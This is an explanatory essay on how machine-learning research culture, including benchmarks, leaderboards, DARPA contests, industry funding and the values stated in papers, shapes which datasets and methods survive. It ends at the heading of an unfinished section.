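# How machine-learning research culture shapes datasets and AI systems

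## What the claim is and how machine-learning research is done

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes out. Given enough photographs labelled "dog" or "cat", a program can learn to sort new ones. The field's research culture is the set of norms its members share about what counts as progress, which papers deserve publication and whose work earns credit. Historians, sociologists, philosophers and some machine-learning researchers argue that these norms affect which datasets people collect, which methods survive and which systems companies build. Technical merit also matters, which the argument allows, and the dispute is over how much is left for culture to explain.

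### From a task to a published paper

A project starts with a task, such as naming the bird species in a sound recording, and a dataset, such as several thousand recordings already labelled with the right species. The researcher splits the dataset in two and uses the larger part to train a program, called a model. The model guesses the species in each recording, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its guesses closer to the labels. The researcher uses the rest of the data, called the test set, only to score the finished method. A model could memorise every training recording, so the researcher can only tell whether it will work on new recordings by testing it on ones outside the training data.

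Researchers must choose many settings that training doesn't determine, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They try many combinations and keep those that score best, a practice they call tuning. A careful researcher sets aside part of the training data for tuning and doesn't use the test set until the end. The researcher then compares the new method's test score with those of existing methods, called baselines, and especially with the state of the art, the best score reported so far. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their leading work at conferences, so the next step is to submit a paper to one. A few other researchers review the paper and recommend that the organisers accept or reject it. If the organisers accept it, researchers on later projects try to beat its score.

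A benchmark is a fixed task with a dataset and a scoring rule, used to compare methods. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks methods by benchmark score. The table below gives invented results for a bird-call benchmark with 2,000 recordings in its test set.

| Method | Role in the paper | Test recordings named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (copies the label of the most similar training recording) | simple baseline | 71.0% |
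| Decision trees | stronger baseline | 82.4% |
| Neural network from last year's paper | state of the art until now | 88.1% |
| New method, first settings tried | left out of the paper | 87.6% |
| New method, after tuning | the paper's result | 88.9% |

The paper would report four of these rows and a new state of the art. The lead is 0.8 of a percentage point, or 16 recordings. The new method lost on its first settings and moved ahead after tuning. Nobody knows whether last year's network would have gained as much from the same effort, and the researcher had little reason to find out.

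A 1999 leaderboard for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, shows something similar in real scores. Hardt and Recht (2021) reprint it in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook with a long chapter on datasets. A nearest-neighbour method got 5.0% of the test digits wrong, and a small neural network got 4.7% wrong. Straightening the slanted digits beforehand cut the errors to 2.4% for nearest neighbour and 1.6% for the network. A researcher who compared the network with straightening to nearest neighbour without it could have reported a threefold improvement, most of which came from the straightening. The best method on the leaderboard had 0.7% errors and the next-best methods had 0.8%, a difference of ten digits on a test set of 10,000. Drawing a different 10,000 digits would by itself change either score by about as much.

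The procedure also relies on a fresh test set. Hardt and Recht explain that once researchers revise their models in response to test scores, the statistical guarantee behind the scores no longer holds. A standard textbook warned about this in 1973, calling it "training on the testing data". Researchers now run tens of thousands of evaluations on popular test sets. The highest of many scores also tends to be partly due to luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

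In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) argue that these datasets and habits spread beyond universities. Researchers move back and forth between universities and companies, and their methods go with them into products. They tend to regard a company's much larger data as different in scale but rarely in kind. The paper bases this argument on how the field works and does not measure how much spreads this way.

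### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that culture shapes machine learning can mean quite different things, and evidence that settles one version of it may be irrelevant to another.

The mildest version of the claim is that the field's norms affect which of several finished methods people adopt. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020), which draws on the philosophy of science, illustrates this with two methods, one that performs better with little data and another that performs better with a lot. A community that compares them on huge datasets will choose the second, while one that works with, say, the records of a single hospital would choose the first, even though both measured performance correctly. Dotan and Milli think deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) rose partly in this way, because its success on ImageNet, a very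 large collection of labelled photographs, also drew researchers towards comparisons with plentiful data and computing power, where deep learning does best.

Selection is fairly easy to test because all the methods already exist. Researchers can keep them fixed and change the scoring rule or the amount of data. If an equally defensible rule changes the ranking, then the ranking depends partly on the choice of rule. One would still have to show that researchers followed the ranking when they decided which methods to keep. If the same method wins under every sensible rule, merit is the better explanation.

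A stronger version of the claim, which we can call framing, is that norms affect which problems and data seem worth working on, before there are any methods to rank. As Denton and colleagues point out, a labelled dataset comes with categories, a definition of what to predict and often a measure of success, and anyone who adopts the dataset adopts those decisions too.

One example is the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 United States census and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Hardt and Recht report that researchers on algorithmic fairness, who study whether models treat groups of people differently, adopted it largely because few other public datasets include gender and race. But the large majority of the Black people and of the women in it earn less than $50,000, so a model can do well on both groups by predicting the lower income nearly every time. A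 standard model is right about 85% of the time overall, 91% for Black people and nearly 93% for women. Models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups, which is the problem that worried these researchers, yet they did much of their work on data with nearly the opposite pattern.

Testing a framing claim requires records from before the results were known, showing what the makers of a dataset wanted, what else they considered, what resources they had and why others followed them. Such records exist for the UCI repository, an early public collection of datasets that David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, made available in 1987. Aha wanted to compare nearest-neighbour methods with decision trees, and chose the simple table format already used by Ross Quinlan, who had popularised decision trees. Other researchers adopted the collection quickly because it was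 easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. By 1995 researchers habitually used the collection Aha had made for his own work, and Lorenza Saitta complained at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference that it let people publish dull papers about small variations on existing algorithms. The framing claim fits this history well, but so does the simpler explanation that most researchers' computers could handle only small tables at the time.

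The strongest version of the claim is that, because of the field's norms, researchers never collect some datasets and never develop some methods. This can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe what the field would have been like under other norms.

The oldest benchmark in machine learning shows the difficulty. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people, and Highleyman later mailed copies to other laboratories on punch cards. Woody Bledsoe trained a method on the characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other 10, where it got about 60% wrong. Chao Kong Chow's method got 41.7% wrong with the same split, and a team at the Stanford Research Institute later reduced the error to 31.7%. People misread 15.7% of the same characters. The Stanford team concluded that useful results would require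 larger and better datasets, perhaps with thousands of samples of each character. According to Hardt and Recht, MNIST met that need decades later.

Researchers had asked for this work, but it stayed undone for decades. Norms may well be part of the reason. Fewer than twenty copies of Highleyman's data may ever have circulated, and researchers did not yet expect each other to rank methods on a shared test. But data also had to be stored on punch cards, and Highleyman had left the field by 1963. Nobody can now say how much each cause contributed.

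Dotan and Milli describe how the problem gets worse when many researchers commit to one type of model, because they and their employers also build the software, buy the hardware and gather the data it needs. A neglected rival gets none of this, so its poor score today is weak evidence of what it could have reached with the same support. Researchers can partly make up for the missing comparison by looking at neighbouring fields with different norms, at what happens after a conference changes its rules, or at abandoned ideas that somebody later revives. Revivals are the most vivid of these and probably the most misleading, because people seldom write about an abandoned idea that fails a second time.

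### What kinds of evidence exist

Research on these claims draws on histories, the coding of published papers, counts of dataset use and statistical re-tests.

Histories reconstruct how a practice took hold. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), for instance, contrasts two ways of judging research: the slow sorting of work through peer review and citation, and formal metrics that measure one or a few qualities, such as accuracy. For datasets, Denton and colleagues propose a "genealogy", a critical history of how a dataset was made, by whom, and under what constraints and assumptions. They would read the documentation, interview the makers, trace how the dataset became authoritative, and observe people at work in the main laboratories. These methods suit the framing claim best, but their weakness is that historians mostly study datasets that succeeded.

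Researchers code papers by drawing a sample and marking each one against a list of categories, such as whether it explains who labelled the data. One such project, which Denton and colleagues cite, examined more than a hundred articles that used Twitter data and found no consistent documentation practice. Other people can repeat the coding to check the results. Coding captures only what authors wrote, which may be what they thought reviewers wanted, though that is also worth knowing in a study of norms. Counting how often datasets are used is simpler still. It can show that a community has concentrated on a few datasets, but not whether it chose them for quality or out of habit.

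Re-tests check a published result or ranking again on fresh data or under fairer conditions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* did this with more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, which runs prediction competitions. During each contest, entrants could see a public ranking based on one held-out set and keep adjusting their models to it. The final ranking came from a second held-out set, used only once. Models fitted to the quirks of the first set should have scored worse on the second. The analysis found little evidence of substantial overfitting, contrary to what textbook warnings would suggest.

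Hardt (2025) sets out the critics' complaints about narrow goals, gaming of the scores, and poor transfer to the real world in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The book's preface gives the main reply to the critics, which is that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. This is a strong reply to the suspicion that the field has been picking winners more or less arbitrarily. It is a much weaker reply to the omission claim, since a community can be very good at what it pursues and still neglect other things.

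### Earlier critics of AI

Criticism of AI's research culture predates its leaderboards. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected to how AI researchers named their programs. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what needs to be shown. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood. The note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that Melanie Mitchell, another AI researcher, has since adopted his phrase for this habit. McDermott also said that other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults.

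The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the culture from outside, through long fieldwork among the builders of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by following hundreds of hand-written rules. The builders, called knowledge engineers, got these rules by interviewing experts. According to Roy's summary in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Forsythe found that they saw knowledge as something straightforward in an expert's head, didn't watch experts at work, and usually interviewed only one. The programs therefore left out what experts know but can't put into words, and what they know only together with colleagues. Expert systems were notorious for failing abruptly on cases just outside their rules. The engineers considered this a technical fault, but Forsythe attributed part of it to their unspoken assumptions. Roy objects that the software may have shaped the assumptions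 instead, because people whose software accepts only formal rules will come to think of knowledge as formal rules. Roy also notes that AI researchers outside expert systems held richer views of knowledge.

The fullest insider account is by Agre (1997), who took a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In AI at the time, a result meant a working program. Critics were told they were welcome to build a better one, and those who questioned the whole project of formalising human activity could expect to be dismissed as lovers of vagueness. Ambiguous technical terms made dissent harder still. "Planning" had a narrow meaning, a data structure much like a computer program, and a loose one that covered any orderly behaviour, so a colleague who doubted the first seemed to be denying the second. Agre spent years looking for an original thesis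 topic and found that each one led back to a handful of known solutions. It helped to keep a notebook, in which Agre spent a couple of years recording episodes from everyday life, such as the small recurring nuisances of washing dishes, until they no longer fitted the field's concepts.

Agre's account is about as close as anyone gets to direct evidence for the omission claim, because in it a researcher reports which ideas had been hard to think, and why. But it is one person's recollection, written years later, after he had left. Agre also acknowledges that the same laboratory gave great freedom to students it considered clever, and that a fellowship from a foundation that supported military research helped to pay for months of reading in phenomenology and literary theory. As a remedy, he proposed a "critical technical practice", in which researchers would examine their own assumptions as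 part of their technical work. Nearly thirty years later, *Abstracted Away* (2026), by researchers in the field, reports a variety of attempts at this but still describes AI's research cultures as having long lacked it.

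## How ranking on shared tests took over AI research, and which methods faded

When Agre trained in AI, a working program counted as a result, but researchers had no agreed way to tell which of two working programs was better. Researchers now rank nearly everything on shared tests. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson explain the change in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using archives, a count of published papers, and 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives. They think ranking rescued the field when researchers couldn't settle their arguments, but later helped turn it into a monoculture, in which one approach, building ever-larger neural networks, crowded out the others.

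### AI before the contests

People usually date AI as a field to a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and its leading figures soon disagreed about what they were building. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs that solved problems the way people do, with rules of thumb. John McCarthy wanted formal logic. Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to come from many limited modules working together, while the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built simple neural networks. Experiments couldn't settle the disagreement, because the researchers didn't agree on whether a good theory should resemble the brain, resemble the mind or be mathematically tidy. Their computers could also handle only toy problems, such as moving blocks in a simulated world. A method that worked on a toy problem usually failed on a bigger one, because the number of possibilities to search grew very quickly.

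Their main funder was DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and it attached few conditions. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early computing work, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" In 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million, much of which went to Minsky, and a few elite universities received similar sums every year for decades. According to a history DARPA commissioned, its programme managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to judge the work. The researchers kept a code of silence about each other's failures, so the managers watched speakers for signs of nervousness.

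In these conditions, bold promises were valuable. Simon predicted in 1957 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. An influential attack could also discredit an approach. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved the simplest neural networks can't solve a certain class of easy problems and dismissed most of the existing writing on neural networks. Interest in the approach then collapsed for years. By 1984 McCarthy was publicly asking for better standards. Soon afterwards the market for expert systems failed, and much of the money disappeared.

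Koch and Peterson call the way most sciences judge basic research "organic" evaluation. A few reviewers decide whether a paper is published, and over the following years other researchers adopt or ignore it based on its novelty, cost, simplicity and many other qualities. No one directs this process, and its outcome cannot be reduced to a single number. "Formal" evaluation requires a central organiser, standard conditions and one or two agreed values, and it gives an immediate result. Most sciences use both. Biologists may take years to accept or reject a theory about how a bacterium behaves, but doctors want a clinical trial before they use a drug based on it. AI was unusual because its organic evaluation never produced agreement, and formal evaluation then spread across nearly the whole field instead of staying in applied work.

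### The speech contests

Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Funding largely stopped until the mid-1980s, apart from one programme in the early 1970s. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. DARPA would choose the task and the measure, and score each team's program on recordings the team had never heard. The winner would get the grant, but every team had to share its methods. In this approach, officially named the Common Task Framework and also known as the common task method, a field organises itself around shared data, a hidden test set and one agreed score.

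Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon relied on hand-written rules. The company BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats speech as a chain of unseen sounds, each producing a stretch of audio with some probability. The model learns those probabilities from recordings. BBN's program got slightly more words right. That might have been luck, but the next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical method won clearly. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) instead says that Wayne introduced the scheme in 1986. It adds that the US standards institute, NIST, made the test data and did the scoring as a neutral party.

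The measure was crude, since it counted every word equally, regardless of how much it mattered to the meaning. Yet it settled in two years a dispute that years of argument had not. Scores can bury unfashionable ideas, but here they rescued one that experts had dismissed. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, and John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss them as "dumb engineering". But computers had only recently become fast enough, and recordings plentiful enough, to train such models, so a contest ten years earlier might well have gone the other way.

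Few people liked the scheme at first. Sceptical officials repeated Pierce's joke about gasoline, and one researcher complained that it was like being in first grade again. Soon, as Orr and Kang describe, teams were scoring their own systems every hour, and some laboratories joined the contests without DARPA money. The linguist Mark Liberman later compared the repeated training and testing to gambling and called it "addictive". *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) quotes this remark alongside Theodore Porter's finding that American army engineers took up cost-benefit analysis only under political pressure. Outsiders who distrust experts tend to ask for numbers, and the experts may then come to like the numbers for their own reasons. Campolo adds that a benchmark reduces conflict, because people who accept it can leave their theoretical quarrels aside and work on the next small improvement.

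The practice spread quickly. DARPA and NIST started a yearly contest in text retrieval in 1992. A year later, researchers at Bell Labs turned some of NIST's data into MNIST, a handwriting benchmark that gave vision researchers a common test. Conferences began to run their own contests, and companies began to sponsor them. According to Koch and Peterson, papers eventually needed a state-of-the-art score, rather than theoretical novelty, to get into the leading conferences, though such a score wasn't always enough.

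Orr and Kang compare ranking on shared tests to a sport. A standard basketball court makes a win in Toronto comparable to one in New Orleans, and a shared dataset makes the results of different methods comparable in the same way. Such comparisons can be very useful. When Highleyman and Kamentsky tried a published method on their handwritten characters in the early 1960s, it got 19.6% of them right, whereas its inventors had reported 78.4%.

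But a leaderboard can also correctly measure progress towards a goal that is no longer useful. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program. It released 100 million ratings, and more than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. The winners reached the target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used their system. Its engineers judged that the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of running it. By then the company was also streaming films, so it could see what people watched and cared less about predicting their ratings.

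### How a single score narrows a field

Researchers who need a new state of the art to get a paper accepted can make a small change to the current leading method, whose code and settings are often public, and this will probably bring a small gain. A quite different method may need years of tuning just to match the leader. Koch and Peterson argue that building on the leader is the safest choice for a career. When thousands of people make that choice, rival methods fall further behind because they get too little tuning, as Dotan and Milli warned, and newcomers have even less reason to try them.

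Researchers competed on benchmarks for about 25 years without converging on one method, which this argument doesn't seem to explain. Decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all had supporters, and most were popular for a few years. Koch and Peterson give two reasons. The methods were about equally accurate with the small datasets and slow computers of the time, and researchers still judged work by other standards as well. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for papers with theoretical and psychological analysis as well as experiments. Many papers included learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so an author could get credit for a method that learned from little data. The main mathematical theories also gave researchers reasons to value economy. Leslie Valiant's theory dealt with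 whether a method could reach a given accuracy with limited data and computing time, and Vladimir Vapnik's linked good predictions to simple models.

Then researchers learned to train neural networks on graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, and large labelled datasets became available. The other methods couldn't use the chips and data as well. After a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, the surest way to raise a score was to make the network and its dataset bigger.

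This explanation relies so heavily on chips and data that the scoring rule may add little to it. If one method becomes far better at what everybody wants, people will drop the others however they judge research. Koch and Peterson respond that neural networks were better at one thing, but were harder to interpret than many of their rivals and needed more data and electricity. They argue that a field that also gave credit for being interpretable and using less data and electricity would have kept more of the rivals going. That is plausible, since some users badly need a model they can interpret, but nobody can say how many researchers would have stayed with the other methods.

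Koch and Peterson checked their history against 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords belonging to five approaches. They then used a statistical model to estimate how fast new papers on each approach were appearing, and when that rate changed by more than chance would explain. The rate for neural networks rose sharply in 2013. The rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share shrank fast because the field was growing exponentially.

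The other methods "faded" only in that research on them stopped growing. Koch and Peterson point out that millions of data scientists still use them where a deep network is impractical or other qualities matter more. Keywords are also an imprecise measure, since an abstract may mention an old method only to say that the new one beats it. The timing is weak evidence about the cause, because researchers would have moved to neural networks in 2013 whether they were chasing scores or neural networks had simply become the better tool.

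In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there until 2022. For each year, they measured how closely the text of a researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. From 2013 on, in years when a researcher scored ten points higher, their papers ranked nearly two percentile points lower in citations, after adjustment for who their co-authors were. Before 2013 there was no such difference. However, a ten-point higher score was also associated with about 0.3 more papers a year.

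Researchers could still publish at these conferences while staying close to their earlier work, but their colleagues cited those papers less. This effect is small among the many influences on citations, and the measure doesn't record whether anyone used neural networks. Bao and colleagues also found that previously successful researchers were slower to change direction, which suggests that the shift gave less established researchers an opportunity.

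The field narrowed further after 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network in which each word of a passage can draw directly on every other word. Transformers were first used for translation, and by 2022 they also topped leaderboards for images and speech. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) acknowledge that this shift has a benefit, since image and language researchers can now easily read each other's papers. But they worry that the field is becoming dependent on its past choices, and suggest that transformers may owe some of their lead over older image networks to the attention researchers have given them.

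### Lotteries

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested how much model rankings depend on the choice of tasks. They used SuperGLUE, a benchmark that averages scores on eight language tasks, and ranked the same set of more than 55 models on every possible selection of those tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three. On another benchmark, for transformers that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five individual tasks they list.

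They also looked at GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. Seven of its eight tasks require a program to compare two pieces of text, which suits transformers. A different but equally sensible set of tasks might have encouraged other designs. Every paper they found with more than 500 citations that improved on pretrained language models used GLUE.

The SuperGLUE result is good evidence that the community can't be sure which of several similar models is best, but weaker evidence about methods that disappeared. Most of the models were variants of the transformer, and an average over four tasks is noisier than one over eight, so the order would have changed somewhat whichever tasks were chosen. To show that the choice of benchmark had made a whole approach disappear, someone would have to revive that approach, tune it as carefully as its competitors and find that it won on other reasonable tasks.

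An idea can also win because it suits the equipment people already own. Sara Hooker named this the "hardware lottery" in 2020. For example, engineers designed graphics chips for video games, and the chips happened to suit neural networks. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe a method that lost out, the spiking neural network, whose units respond only when their inputs change, as brain cells do. These networks use much less energy, and researchers have known about them since the 1990s, but they are hard to run on standard chips.

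Hardware can't explain everything that researchers pass over, though. In at least one case, the field's norms seem to be a better explanation. Branches of real nerve cells transform signals before the cell adds them up, while artificial neurons add first and transform afterwards. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that copying the brain here would often mean changing just one line of code, but it still hasn't caught on. They think this is because few people in the field care whether a network resembles a brain, so long as it works.

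### Industry's hold on the benchmarks

Once bigger networks meant better scores, the researchers with the most data and computers had an advantage, and many of them worked at Google and Facebook. Both companies hired leading academics and opened large laboratories. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent a little over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. "NIST no longer matters," Ken Church, a former research director at the Chinese company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson.

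The companies published papers and gave away datasets and code, which kept academics working on questions that interested the companies and supplied them with trained recruits. Koch's earlier research found that industry and elite universities together produced most of the benchmarks the field used. Whoever makes a popular benchmark chooses what many other researchers work on. Several interviewees at Apple, Google and Microsoft thought this influence had fixed the field on scaling, or adding more data and computing power. A scientist at Apple called it "the path of least resistance", because it offered a guaranteed small gain rather than an uncertain intellectual breakthrough.

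These interviews are useful because the speakers were criticising their own employers' strategy. They don't show what academics would have done with the same money, and the benchmark count doesn't separate companies from elite universities. Outsiders had been choosing the field's tasks since DARPA picked speech recognition. More recently, the organisations with the most say over the tasks have also been competing on them.

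### Ideas that score badly at first

In the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) worry more about ideas whose eventual use nobody can foresee. They borrow the biological term "exaptation", which describes a trait that evolved for one function later serving another. For example, small bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. A research idea can be reused this way only if it survives until somebody finds the new use, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that ranking makes survival harder for ideas that score badly in the meantime.

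One example is the LSTM, a neural network with a memory that carries information along a sequence. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997, just as the field was moving to support vector machines, and few people cited it for about a decade. It later ran in voice assistants and sustained the line of research that led to the transformer. Neural networks for translation also existed in 1997, but statistical systems did better on the benchmarks and had benefited from years of engineering. Neural systems began to outperform them only around 2014, after computers, data and training methods had improved.

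These cases show that a low score can be a bad guide to an idea's future, but they are less convincing as evidence that ranking caused the delay. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation. Slow computers could explain most of the delay. The opposite happened earlier, when linguists dismissed hidden Markov models and a contest brought them back. Ranking seems to hinder ideas while they are immature and help them once they work, whatever experts think of them.

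Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but suggest that conferences use several scoring schemes, perhaps one that rewards accuracy and one that rewards novelty, and accept the best papers from each. When papers are nearly equal, organisers could choose partly by lottery, as some research funders already do. Some of the protected work would fail, so they would support it for a limited period and then check what came of it. They argue most strongly for these changes in AI safety research, where people still disagree about what counts as success.

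### Two replies, and Donoho's exchange with Recht

Lotfi and colleagues accept the obvious objection that ranking on shared tests has worked, and list AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and today's language models among its products. But they say that benchmarks mostly drew on ideas earlier researchers had developed. A few people kept working on neural networks through decades when the field had lost interest, and without them there would have been no neural network to win the 2012 contest. This history is fair, but it doesn't show that the field has now stopped doing exploratory work, which would need evidence about how much of it goes on today.

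Another objection is that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost, so no evidence could ever refute the argument. Lotfi and colleagues concede that the particular losses are invisible, but they compare the situation to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will turn out to matter. As observable evidence, they cite a study of 110,000 AI papers, which found that the variety of topics had stopped growing and that work involving companies was less varied than academic work. The comparison with conservation is imperfect because a published method, unlike an extinct species, can be revived, as the LSTM was. When a method fades, the field mainly loses the people who know how to make it work, along with the software and years of tuning, all of which are hard to rebuild.

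The statistician Donoho gives the fullest defence of the field's habits in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He calls them "frictionless reproducibility" and credits them with the striking progress in AI. A blog post, *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* (2023), lists the three ingredients as shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. With all three, a student can download the best current method, run it, change it and find out almost at once whether the change helped. The post contrasts this with fields such as social psychology, where researchers built on findings that others couldn't reproduce.

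Donoho argued in 2017, in a passage Campolo quotes, that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those areas where people applied the common task method systematically. The pattern may be real, but the causation could run in either direction. People set up contests where they can define a score and expect it to rise, and progress is easiest in those areas anyway.

According to *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the textbook with Hardt, makes a similar point in his reply to Donoho's article, one of 16 discussions the journal printed with it. Lotfi and colleagues quote him describing machine learning as "a massively parallel genetic algorithm". A genetic algorithm produces many variations on a solution, keeps those that score best and varies them again. Recht adds that the field fixates on goals that allow this kind of hill climbing,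 which means accepting any step that raises the score, and ignores other goals. Hill climbing quickly finds the best solution near its starting point, but it can't reach a better one if that requires first accepting a lower score, and it doesn't help with goals that nobody can score.

Recht and Donoho both describe a fast collective search, but they differ on how much it matters that the search misses things. Donoho himself mentions a drawback in *Data Science at the Singularity*, where he writes that the move to frictionless reproducibility "erases memories of much that came before".

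Recht had been in a similar argument in 2017, when he and Ali Rahimi received an award at NeurIPS for an older paper. In their speech, they compared deep learning to alchemy because people trained networks by trial and error without understanding why they worked. Koch and Peterson report that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was livid. He replied that preferring a method because it has a theory is like searching for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. His criticism applies equally to preferring a problem because it has a leaderboard.

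Donoho's explanation also has trouble accounting for progress since 2020. OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its main models after GPT-3 that year, so one of his three ingredients is partly missing at the frontier, yet progress didn't slow down. Perhaps a large company can now share data and code freely enough among its own staff, or perhaps openness mattered less than Donoho thinks.

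### Whether the field merely scales

Some of Koch and Peterson's interviewees thought the gains from scaling were already running out. François Chollet, who created a widely used programming library for deep learning, told them the field had been in "diminishing returns territory for years". He said the cost of companies' training runs had risen from $1 million to $100 million, while the models had become perhaps twice as good. He expected researchers to look for new directions once the current approach stopped producing gains.

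That reading was reasonable in 2024 but no longer holds. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast as before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Epoch AI also reports a similar acceleration of 40% in October 2024 on a benchmark from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the best models had largely exhausted the room for improvement on the leading benchmarks by mid-2026. Chollet may still have been partly right about new directions, since companies had added new training methods to the earlier approach of using more data and bigger networks. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before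 they answer, and with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

Algorithms have also become more efficient, so developers need less computing power to reach the same level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and uses it to estimate how fast efficiency is improving. Its estimates are higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them.

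If developers are getting more out of each calculation, the field is not merely scaling. Koch and Peterson claim that network design saw essentially no major innovation between 2017 and 2021, when their history stops. That could be true of the period, but they add in their conclusion that the expense of scaling has since spurred real innovations, which get more performance from the same data and computing power.

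The effects of scaling and better algorithms are also hard to separate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that draws on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, points out that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with model size. Someone who compared the two using only small computers would have underestimated the transformer. Much of what now counts as algorithmic progress may therefore have been visible only to people who could afford to train larger models.

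None of this refutes the charge of monoculture, because a field can improve its algorithms very quickly while nearly everyone works on variants of the same kind of network. Computing power also still limits who can take part. Koch and Peterson cite an estimate that training Llama 2, a language model from Meta, costs between $1 million and $2 million, which they consider far more than academics can afford. A university group with a promising alternative may therefore be unable to test it at the size where its advantage would appear.

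## Which values machine-learning papers state and which they leave out

Researchers who can't afford to compete on scores could argue for a method on other grounds, such as its usefulness to a hospital or its low running costs. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) checked whether researchers make such arguments by counting the reasons given in 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Half of the papers came from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, so that a passing fashion wouldn't dominate the sample. They chose highly cited papers because these both reflect and shape what researchers in the field want, and conference papers because the page limit makes authors decide what to emphasise.

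### Coding a paper sentence by sentence

Six researchers spent more than a year on the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, which came to over 3,500 sentences. By a "value" they meant any property considered desirable in that kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, so that they would notice if these were missing, and added other values as they found them. In the end they checked every sentence for 75 values. They also graded each paper on how well it connected the work to a need in society and how far it discussed possible harm.

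In the appendices to their preprint, Birhane and colleagues print 100 randomly chosen sentences with the labels they gave them. One begins "In this paper we propose a simple and fast algorithm SVP". The algorithm finds the simplest matrix that satisfies a set of constraints, and the rest of the sentence gives conditions under which it is guaranteed to succeed. The coders looked for what the sentence presents as good. They marked novelty because "propose" implies that the algorithm is new, simplicity for "simple", and speed for "fast". The team later merged speed into a broader value, efficiency. The coders could also have marked theoretical guarantees, since the second half of the sentence reports a proof and they used that label for a similar sentence about training neural networks. The paper as a whole got the lowest grade for both social need and harm because it mentions neither.

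Some labels are less obvious. In another sentence, the authors admit that they studied errors only on the training data. The coders marked this as generalization, the ability to do well on new cases. That is defensible, because people usually apologise only for lacking something desirable. But it means a count of papers that value generalization includes some that don't claim to have achieved it.

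Pairs of coders worked separately on 40% of the papers to check their consistency. They agreed 87% of the time about which values were present, but this overstates their consistency because any one sentence lacks nearly all of the 75 values. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.45 for the values in each paper, 0.60 for the grades on social need and 0.79 for the grades on harm. The coders largely agreed on which values were more common. The study is therefore a better guide to the broad ranking of values than to the values in any particular paper.

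### What the papers promoted

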